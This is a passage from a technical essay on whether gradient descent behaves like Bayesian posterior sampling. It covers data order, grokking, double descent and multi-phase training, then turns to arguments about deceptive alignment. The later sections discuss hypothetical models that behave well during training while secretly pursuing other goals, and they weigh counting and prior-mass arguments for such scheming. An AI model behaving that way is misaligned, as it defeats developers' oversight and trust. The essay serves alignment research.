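| A small change to the set-up changes the results | Only if it alters the prior, architecture or final constraint |
| An early intervention still has an effect after it ends | No |
| The network halfway through training predicts the final one | No, because there is no halfway network |

One commenter on the post argued that even near-perfect agreement between seeds would not rule out path dependence. If all but one in 10^15 random starts led to the same outcome, reaching the exception would take about 50 bits of selection, which a simple nudge to training can easily supply. To illustrate, the commenter trained a small network for about 100 steps with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights, then removed the penalty. For at least 5,000 steps, the network's decision boundary remained different from that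 of a network trained without the penalty. Another commenter accepted that such nudges probably work but did not want to call this path dependence, since the path hardly matters in the training runs people would normally do.

The disagreement is mainly about a word, but the distinction matters for the volume hypothesis. In the linear model with two weights and equal prior variances, gradient descent samples exactly from the posterior, but adding 4 to the difference between the weights before training still adds 4 to the difference after training. So the posterior can predict ordinary runs perfectly and still be wrong about runs in which someone has intervened. Evidence of path dependence under intervention limits where the idealisation applies, but it doesn't refute the agreement measured in runs without intervention.

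### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, on MNLI, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples.

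On new MNLI examples, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test designed to detect models that rely on shortcuts. For example, a model that assumes a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words will conclude from "the doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor. When the subject and object were swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19%. On sentences with a misleading prepositional phrase, it ranged from 4% to 76%.

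Test-set noise explains many smaller differences between seeds, but it can't account for a spread this large. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned BERT-Base 1,000 times on another task. The test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, compared with an estimated 0.21 on an unlimited test set.

The experiment shows that results vary between runs, but this alone doesn't establish path dependence. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss surface has many minima that attract training equally, so the choice among them is essentially arbitrary. A posterior sampler would also choose arbitrarily among solutions of equal volume. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) later reported that the copies that handled word overlap well and those that relied on it lie in separate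 basins of the loss, but a posterior can also have separate clusters. One could test for path dependence by repeating the fine-tuning many times with each of two fixed data orders and comparing the resulting distributions of HANS scores.

The study does expose a weakness in how researchers measure agreement with the posterior. The 100 BERTs would look much more alike on a small set of ordinary test examples, like those Mingard and colleagues used to tell functions apart, than they do on HANS. A close match on ordinary test data may therefore be weak evidence of a match on unusual inputs.

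### Grokking

Networks sometimes memorise their training set and begin to generalise only much later. Power, Burda and colleagues named this behaviour in *Grokking* (2022). They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to fill in tables of operations such as division modulo 97. The network saw half of the table, with each number shown as a symbol that gave no indication of its value. It was almost perfect on this half in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of generalising until step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only after close to a million.

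The delay was much longer with less training data. In another task, when the training set contained 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% multiplies the time by five to eight. With more data, training and validation accuracy rose at more nearly the same time.

A forum commenter argued that the rejection-sampling view can't explain grokking, in which training finds memorisation first and the general rule later. If the rule is simpler than memorisation, and so occupies more volume, rejection sampling should find it first. If the rule isn't simpler, rejection sampling might occasionally find it but would mostly return memorising networks, whereas training reaches the rule and stays there.

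The argument assumes that simplicity corresponds to volume and that the loss constraint is the same early and late in training. If the constraint is zero training error, the second assumption holds and the first is unnecessary. The posterior is then the same at step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, but the trained networks at those steps are completely different, so the posterior can match at most one of them.

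A defender of the model can reply that the constraint should be a threshold on the loss, which keeps tightening after the network stops making training mistakes. As an invented example, suppose the volume of memorising solutions with loss below c is 10^12 × c^20 and that of general ones is c^10. Memorising solutions then have 100 times the volume at c = 0.1, but general ones have 100 million times the volume at c = 0.01. Separate rejection samplers at the two thresholds would reproduce the switch from memorising to general solutions. This defence works only if the volumes really do cross in this way, and it still doesn't explain why the switch takes a million steps.

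Another reply on the forum was that grokking is a special case. On these small algorithmic tasks, roughly one function generalises well, and it has a far higher prior probability than any alternative, so there is no reason to expect results from MNIST to carry over. This reply accepts that the posterior fails on such tasks and assumes that the training runs of interest are more like MNIST. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) give some reason to doubt that assumption in *Omnigrok*, where they induced grokking on images, language and molecules and eliminated it on algorithmic data. They argue that the training loss is low for any sufficiently large weights, while the test loss is low only for weights of intermediate size. A network with large weights can therefore fit the data early and generalise only once its weights have shrunk. Whether grokking occurs is thus not determined by the kind of task,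 though having to induce it on images suggests that it is not the usual outcome there.

Grokking is not unique to SGD either. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression, Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks. They suggest that it may occur wherever complexity and error guide the search for a solution. A Bayesian model can therefore show grokking if one fits it by gradual search, but not if one samples it by independent draws, since these involve no gradual search.

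### Double descent

In double descent, the test error falls, rises and falls again as the network gets larger or trains for longer. Another forum commenter claimed that random sampling wouldn't show this, so SGD can't have exactly the same outcomes. He thought most of the inductive bias could still come from the architecture and initialisation.

Rejection sampling has no training steps, so it cannot by itself model how a network changes during training. In Power and colleagues' modular division experiment, for example, validation loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 and then fell. Rejection sampling can imitate such a curve only if someone tightens the loss threshold by hand.

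For network size, the claim needs an extra assumption, because linear regression provides a counterexample. Gradient descent from a Gaussian start samples exactly from the posterior there, so the two methods have the same test error. Let the inputs be independent standard Gaussian numbers, with N examples, P weights and noise of variance σ² in the targets. For P > N + 1, fitting that noise exactly adds

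σ² N / (P − N − 1)

to the expected squared error on new inputs. With N = 100, this is 100σ² for 102 weights, about σ² for 200, and 0.11σ² for 1,000. Rejection sampling therefore shows the peak and the second descent. It has no counterpart to the first descent, since with fewer than 100 weights no setting fits the noisy targets exactly and it accepts nothing.

The double descent peak comes from forcing the model to fit noise. A soft posterior that allowed for the right amount of noise should largely avoid it. Anyone who cites double descent as an objection to the idealisation therefore needs to specify the loss constraint and show that deep networks differ from the linear case.

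### Several phases of training

After pretraining a language model, developers usually fine-tune it on examples of the desired behaviour and often add reinforcement learning, which rewards some of the model's own outputs. Rejection sampling has one prior and one constraint, so it has no obvious way to represent several phases of training.

The two-weight model shows the difficulty. Both weights start from N(0, 1). The first phase of training uses an example that requires θ1 = 3, and the second uses one that requires θ1 + θ2 = 2. Each phase runs until the loss on its own example is zero.

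| Procedure | Mean of (θ1, θ2) |
|---|---|
| Rejection sampling with the final constraint only | (1, 1) |
| Rejection sampling with both constraints | (3, −1) |
| Gradient descent, first phase then second | (2.5, −0.5) |
| Gradient descent, phases in reverse order | (3, 1) |

When a network is trained in two phases, rejection sampling with only the final constraint ignores the first phase, and requiring both constraints ignores that the second phase can partly undo the first, as fine-tuning can. One could instead treat each phase as a new draw whose prior comes from the previous phase, as RandOpt does with random changes around pretrained weights. But a developer normally continues from one pretrained network, and a prior concentrated on a single point leaves nothing to sample. The modeler therefore has to choose how far to spread the prior around that point, which the original prior doesn't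 determine.

### Changing the order of data in language models

*A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) is the cleanest recent test of order. It fine-tuned language models on pairs of data sources in two consecutive blocks, with the same examples, number of steps and seed in both orders. In one pair, putting a particular source last raised the score on the target task by 7.75 percentage points over shuffled data. Effects in other pairs often differed in size from the predictions. The experiment used one corpus and three seeds. A model may also have partly forgotten the first block by the end, in which case the two orders don't end with the same loss on all the data.

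Order can matter in pretraining as well. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) compared models trained on selected text in order of difficulty with models trained on the same text shuffled. The models trained on ordered text did better in all three settings tested. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), however, models trained in random order and under three curricula went through the same sequence of phases, and differences in training stability were smaller in larger models. Sorting the text by difficulty in that experiment also sorted it by source, so the effects of the two couldn't be separated.

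In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) varied only the early training data. They trained some simple image classifiers on the real task and others on images with random labels, then trained both groups on the same data for a long second phase, mostly on the real task. Narrow networks that had started with random labels stayed less accurate than those that had started on the real task. In wide enough networks, the difference almost disappeared.

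The effect did not disappear in language models with 100 million to 1 billion weights. Models that spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish ended with a higher loss on English than models trained on English from the start, even though the second half was identical. Harwani and Zheng increased the amount of data with model size, so the larger models had no more spare capacity relative to their task than the smaller ones. The comparison is weakened as a test of order because the second group saw English in both halves. A sampler conditioned on all of that group's data should also do better on English.

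Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. They introduced safety data, such as refusals of harmful requests and rewritten harmful text, from the start or after 20% or 60% of pretraining. With standard text generation, the models that began after 20% or 60% were the safest, both before and after all the models received the same instruction tuning. When generation screened out text the model itself flagged as harmful, the models given safety data from the start were the safest. Models that started earlier also saw more safety data in total, but the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, since the models with the most safety data weren't the safest under standard generation.

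Post-training can also have lasting effects. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) used DPO, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, with a setting β that controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. Models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01 scored lower on logic than models trained for 200 steps at 0.01 alone. The experiment used only five seeds, and the first group trained for twice as long. Without a group trained for 400 steps at 0.01, it is unclear whether the earlier setting or the longer training caused the difference.

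*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) gave the two networks in each of 20 pairs different early data and the same final data. Most pairs ended up behaving alike, but their internal representations still differed after 50,000 shared updates. This counts against using the posterior over weights to predict a network's internal representations, but it is consistent with agreement between P_OPT(f|S) and P_B(f|S), which concerns only functions.

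Reinforcement learning is least like a single draw, because the model's behaviour determines its later training data. Suppose the first few answers to earn a reward happen to be long. Training then makes long answers more likely, so more of the next round's rewarded answers are long, and the chance bias towards length can persist. The posterior P_B(f|S) requires a training set S that is the same for every draw, but each reinforcement learning run generates its own.

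## Use of the idealisation in arguments about deceptive alignment

A model is deceptively aligned if it behaves well in training in order to pursue some other aim later. Evan Hubinger gave the best-known argument for expecting such models in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* He distinguishes deceptive alignment from ordinary dishonesty, which needs no ulterior motive. For example, he counts a language model as dishonest if it reproduces a common programming bug even though it in some sense knows the correct code. He illustrates the difference with AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's analogy of a child who inherits a large business and has to choose someone to run it. Some candidates want to help, some only want to please the child, and some behave well until they control the company.

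During training, a deceptive model and an honest one can give the same answers and have the same loss. Which of them training produces is therefore a question about inductive bias. Rejection sampling suggests an answer, which rests on three premises:

1. Training imposes a loss constraint that only capable models meet.
2. Among the models that meet it, training selects in proportion to prior probability.
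3. Deceptive models hold more of that prior probability than honest ones.

Let D be the set of deceptive weight settings that meet the constraint, and H the set of honest ones. Under rejection sampling,

P(D | accepted) / P(H | accepted) = P_par(D) / P_par(H)

The acceptance probability cancels, so the odds of getting a deceptive model depend only on the prior.

### How tightly loss constrains training

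Hubinger assumes that developers will eventually train on tasks so hard and varied that a model can do well only by fully understanding what they want. His example is an agent in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of to get the coin. Moving the coin around removes this ambiguity, and Hubinger imagines developers removing every such ambiguity.

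Models that pass such training can still differ in why they do what the developers want. Hubinger calls a model internally aligned if it has exactly the intended goal, and corrigibly aligned if its goal is to find out what the developers want and do it. A deceptive model has some other long-term goal and behaves well to protect it. Hubinger compares the three, in an analogy borrowed from the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, to Jesus Christ, Martin Luther and Blaise Pascal, who all follow the Bible perfectly. Christ does so because he shares God's values, Luther because he wants to do whatever the text requires, and Pascal because he fears hell.

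Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, challenged this use of loss in a forum exchange with Hubinger. He objected that people often describe an algorithm in words, judge that it would have a lower loss than some alternative, and conclude that SGD will favour it. He argued that loss doesn't constrain training that tightly. Developers often stop training early to use their computing power more efficiently, so they don't get the lowest loss available. Distillation, which trains a small network to imitate the outputs of a larger one, also gives the small network a substantially lower loss than ordinary training from random weights would, even if that training runs to convergence. Ordinary training can therefore miss better solutions that the same network could express.

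Hubinger replied that training strongly favours models that do well, whether or not they are trying to, and that an honest model need not think about training at all. He described SGD as selecting on some unknown combination of loss and inductive bias. He proposed studying it by asking which model has the lowest loss at a given level of inductive bias, or which model the inductive bias favours most at a given loss.

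A weighted sum shows how these questions are related. Let C(θ) = −ln P_par(θ), which is large for weights that are improbable under the prior, and suppose that θ* minimises

L(θ) + λC(θ)

for some λ > 0. Then no weights with the same C have a lower loss, and no weights with the same loss have a smaller C, so θ* answers both questions. Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), reports the same suggestion from Hubinger but is not convinced that it makes the choice of question irrelevant. Suppose someone is searching very hard for the cheapest house but also has other criteria that we understand poorly. To predict which house they will buy, Carlsmith would look at the price. Turner went further and denied that anyone knows SGD to select on such a combination.

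Turner's examples count against the prediction that training finds the model with the lowest loss. They are weaker evidence against rejection sampling, which only requires a loss below some threshold. If a run stops early, one can set the threshold at its final loss. But a threshold loose enough to describe real training may also admit models that understand much less than Hubinger assumes. Suppose these models have a million times as much prior mass as honest models, and deceptive models have ten times as much as honest ones. Rejection sampling would then return a deceptive model ten times as often as an honest one, but still only about once in 100,000 runs.

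### Whether training follows the prior

Because researchers understand inductive biases poorly, Hubinger considers two scenarios. With high path dependence, different training runs can produce very different models, and the probability of a model depends on how many steps lead to it and how much each step improves performance. With low path dependence, similar training processes converge to essentially the same simple solution, regardless of what happened early in training. He leans slightly towards low path dependence but considers both plausible, with a continuum between them.

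Hubinger cites the work of Mingard and colleagues as part of his evidence for low path dependence. He takes it to show that a Gaussian prior over the weights, together with the parameter-function map, explains most of the inductive bias of deep learning. This is close to what they claim, but it doesn't imply that runs converge to one solution, since draws from the posterior also vary. For the same reason, the varied BERT models he cites don't establish high path dependence.

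A more serious problem with applying these measurements to deception is that they count a deceptive model and an honest one as the same function if both give the same labels to the test inputs. Hubinger describes the comparison as one between final sets of weights, but Mingard and colleagues compared the labels that networks gave to a small set of ordinary test inputs. Suppose that one such function has a posterior probability of 30% and that 30% of training runs also find it. The two probabilities match exactly, but among the networks that compute this function, nine in ten of the posterior samples could be deceptive and nine in ten of the trained networks honest, or the reverse.

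The posterior also requires a fixed training set, which reinforcement learning does not have. When a listener asked about models that influence their own future training, Hubinger answered that one can count everything as training until the model first has the chance to do something catastrophic. That defines where training ends, but the training set is still not fixed, because each run generates its own data.

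Carlsmith is more cautious about this premise. He mentions that training may favour simple functions because SGD approximates a Bayesian sampler, but offers this only as one possible reason and says he hasn't investigated it in depth. He is more persuaded by the explanation that a simpler algorithm leaves more weights free for other uses that improve performance.

Carlsmith also points out an odd consequence of combining a strong simplicity bias with the assumption that the path training takes doesn't matter. If training favours deceptive models because their goals can be simpler, it should produce the simplest possible long-term goal, even one that never came up in training. If that goal happened to be maximising hydrogen, an agent that had spent its whole training collecting gold coins would end up wanting to maximise hydrogen. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions, perhaps partly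 because he is sceptical about ignoring the path.

However, evidence against rejection sampling would not refute Hubinger's conclusion, because his argument for the high path-dependence scenario does not use prior mass. In that scenario, a model starts with rough proxies for what the developers want, such as an unreliable coin detector, while its understanding of the world steadily improves. At some point, its understanding of the developers' aims becomes more accurate than its proxies, and gradient descent can improve performance by closing this gap.

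Hubinger describes two ways training could change a model that pursues proxies for what its developers want. The first is to replace the proxies with a pointer to what the developers want. He expects this to take many steps, because a slightly wrong pointer fails in some situations, just as a duckling that takes the first thing it sees to be its mother is sometimes wrong. The second is to extend the existing proxies into long-term goals. He argues that this takes few steps and helps immediately, since a model that wants to keep getting coins forever, and understands training, has a reason to do whatever training rewards. Testing this argument requires evidence about the order in which models acquire goals and knowledge, rather than about the volume of parameter space that each kind of model occupies.

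### How much prior mass deceptive models hold

For the low path-dependence scenario, Hubinger first counts the ways to be each kind of model. There is essentially one way to share God's values exactly, there are several ways to be devoted to the Bible, and a Pascal can have any long-term goal. He then makes the argument more concrete by comparing the length of the code needed to write down each model's algorithm. He assumes that the models share a world model and a procedure for pursuing goals, and differ only in the goal itself. An internally aligned model has to specify everything the developers want, a corrigibly aligned model has to specify a correct pointer to it, and a deceptive model has to specify only the simplest long-term goal. If the developers want something more complex than that, the aligned models need longer code than the deceptive one.

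The number of possible goals matters less here than it seems to. Suppose the prior gives weight 2^-K to an algorithm with a description of K bits, and a deceptive model uses m of those bits to specify its goal. If every string of m bits names a usable goal, there are 2^m deceptive models, but each has 2^-m times the weight it would have with no goal to specify. These factors cancel. If an honest model needs k bits for its goal, and deceptive models need s bits of additional machinery that honest ones can do without, the ratio is

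P_par(D) / P_par(H) = 2^(k − s)

Hubinger's argument implies that k is large and s is small. A deceptive model has to work out what the developers want from its own goal, but Hubinger counts this as extra computation, not extra code. He concedes that it makes the model slower, so a bias towards fast algorithms would favour honest models. One critic replied that a network can't separate computation from code so neatly, because the circuits that carry out the extra reasoning also take up weights. Hubinger agreed that these circuits take up weights, but he did not think it follows that storing the result of the reasoning instead would make a model simpler.

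Carlsmith argues that k may be very small. A deceptive model has to understand what the developers want, so every model under comparison already represents it, and an honest model only has to use that representation as its goal. An efficient scheme needs at most 50 bits on average to pick out one of 2^50 concepts. At one weight per bit, a deceptive model would save at most about 50 weights, or one twenty-billionth of a network with a trillion weights.

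Whether this is a small advantage depends on how simplicity affects training. If simplicity helps only by freeing weights for other uses, 50 out of a trillion hardly matter. Under rejection sampling with the prior above, though, 50 bits multiply the odds of deception by 2^50, or about 10^15. The advantage could also disappear easily. If each weight takes one of 16 values, as in the student network used to illustrate the bound from Buzaglo and colleagues, fixing a weight takes four bits. If the extra reasoning needs 13 more fixed weights, s is 52 and the odds become four to one in favour of honesty.

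No one has measured k or s in a real network, let alone to within a few bits. The prior over random weights also need not equal 2^-K, since the coding argument gives only an upper limit. We can use the formula to see what the premise depends on, but not to determine whether the premise is true.

### The dispute over counting arguments

In a widely discussed essay, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticised counting arguments for deception. They took the argument to be that deceptive functions outnumber honest ones among those that do well in training, so SGD will probably find a deceptive one. By the same reasoning, networks would never generalise, since functions that fit the training data but fail on new inputs vastly outnumber those that succeed. Networks do generalise, so SGD does not choose uniformly among the functions that fit. Rejection sampling doesn't either, because its prior over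 functions is extremely uneven.

Hubinger replied that he had never meant to count functions, which he considers an unsound way to reason. He usually has in mind programs, written as bit strings and weighted by a prior. He thinks one should use the prior closest to deep learning that is still simple enough to analyse. He partly caused the misunderstanding himself. When a listener at the talk asked what he meant by "model space", he said he usually meant either the space of weights or the space of functions.

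Belrose thought that counting programs made the argument worse. Solomonoff induction, an ideal form of learning that gives shorter programs more prior weight, is physically impossible, and gradient descent works very differently. She also rejected the assumption that there is a definite fact about which program a network implements. She argued that if the count is over weights instead, the claim that more settings are deceptive is empirical and could easily be false. She pointed out that the Gaussian process for infinitely wide networks is already a prior of the kind Hubinger wanted. He said this was exactly the sort of counting argument he likes, but that it is hard to connect such a prior to a high-level property like deception. She challenged him to make the argument with that prior, and said she had not seen such an argument anywhere.

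Hubinger is right that the count has to be weighted, and the 2^-K calculation shows how much difference the weighting makes. But under a weighted count, the number of possible deceptive goals is not evidence by itself. Someone has to show that the total prior mass of those goals is large. Belrose and Pope's objection refutes the uniform count over functions, but it does not show that this prior mass is small.

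Carlsmith also distrusts inferring a probability directly from a count, which he calls the strict counting argument. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and we don't know which food Bob prefers, we can infer little from that ratio about where he ate. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" counting argument, which he admits is unprincipled. There seem to be many ways for a model to become deceptive and still do well, so he takes deception seriously unless there is a strong reason why training would avoid it.

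He illustrates the limits of counting by supposing that there are 2^100 deceptive goals for every non-deceptive one. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the space of goals, 100 extra steps are enough to overcome that ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million. This reply works only if gradient descent favours honest models, which it would not do if honest and deceptive models had exactly equal loss.

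Under the soft posterior, probability falls exponentially with the summed loss, so a total advantage of 69.3 nats would cancel the ratio of 2^100 (about e^69.3). Spread over a trillion training tokens, that is only about 7 × 10^-11 nats per token. Carlsmith thinks deceptive models might have a disadvantage because their extra reasoning uses resources. Hubinger argues that they perform as well as their understanding allows, while other models may fail to use everything they know. SGD does not sample exactly from the soft posterior and may not respond to such small differences, but neither side can assume that the losses are equal.

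### When the difference is smaller than the error

One forum commenter complained that people took the equivalence between SGD and rejection sampling far too seriously. His example was asking GPT-3, an early language model, how many bonks are in a quoit. First-order agreement between SGD and the posterior is a reason to expect an answer in English rather than a random string of characters. But it may not determine whether the model answers "three" or objects that the question is nonsense, because that could depend on second-order differences between the two. The commenter thought most properties relevant to alignment were of this kind, though he allowed that the posterior might strongly favour one answer.

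The measurements on MNIST show how large this problem could be. For most of the functions that Mingard and colleagues sampled, the probabilities under SGD and under the posterior differed by less than a factor of ten. Suppose the same accuracy held for deceptive and honest models, and deceptive ones were ten times as likely under the prior. If both probabilities could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the odds of deception after training could lie between one to ten and a thousand to one. If these were the only two possibilities, the probability of deception would be between 9% and 99.9%.

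The objection doesn't apply if the prior strongly favours one kind of model. With prior odds of 10^15 to one, for example, the same errors would still leave odds of at least 10^13 to one. But an error of only a factor of ten is optimistic for a large network. Scherlis and Belrose estimated the probability of landing near the trained Pythia 31M at one in 10^(3.6×10^8). Even if the logarithm of SGD's probability matched the logarithm of the volume to one part in a million, the probability and the volume could differ by 360 orders of magnitude. The errors for two similar models might largely cancel, but none of the experiments has tested this for models that differ in their goals.

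### Optimistic and pessimistic uses

The idealisation doesn't support either side by itself. John Schulman wrote in a forum comment that SGD being Bayesian is interesting only if the prior is also interesting. He also doubted that SGD works well because it is Bayesian. If that were the reason, a closer approximation to the posterior should work better, but Wenzel and colleagues found that lowering the temperature of the posterior improved performance on new data.

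People who accept a prior in favour of simplicity still disagree about what it implies. The online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the dangers of advanced AI, explains why an AI would pursue unintended aims by pointing out that there are many ways to perform well in training. A forum critic objected that this reasoning would also rule out things that deep learning does successfully, such as language models following instructions in languages that their instruction training did not cover. He cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues on the coin-collecting game, in which randomising the coin's position in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the agent's behaviour. An enormous number of strange policies would also have fitted those episodes, but they all seem more complicated than going to the coin.

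Another participant replied that undesirable solutions with low loss still vastly outweigh the desirable ones under any reasonable version of the neural network prior he could think of. Both considered which solutions fit the data and how probable those solutions are under the prior, but they reached opposite conclusions. The coin experiment is good evidence that training does not pick at random among all the policies that fit the data. It can't show whether the prior favours honest models over deceptive ones, because a deceptive agent would have collected the coin in the randomised episodes too.
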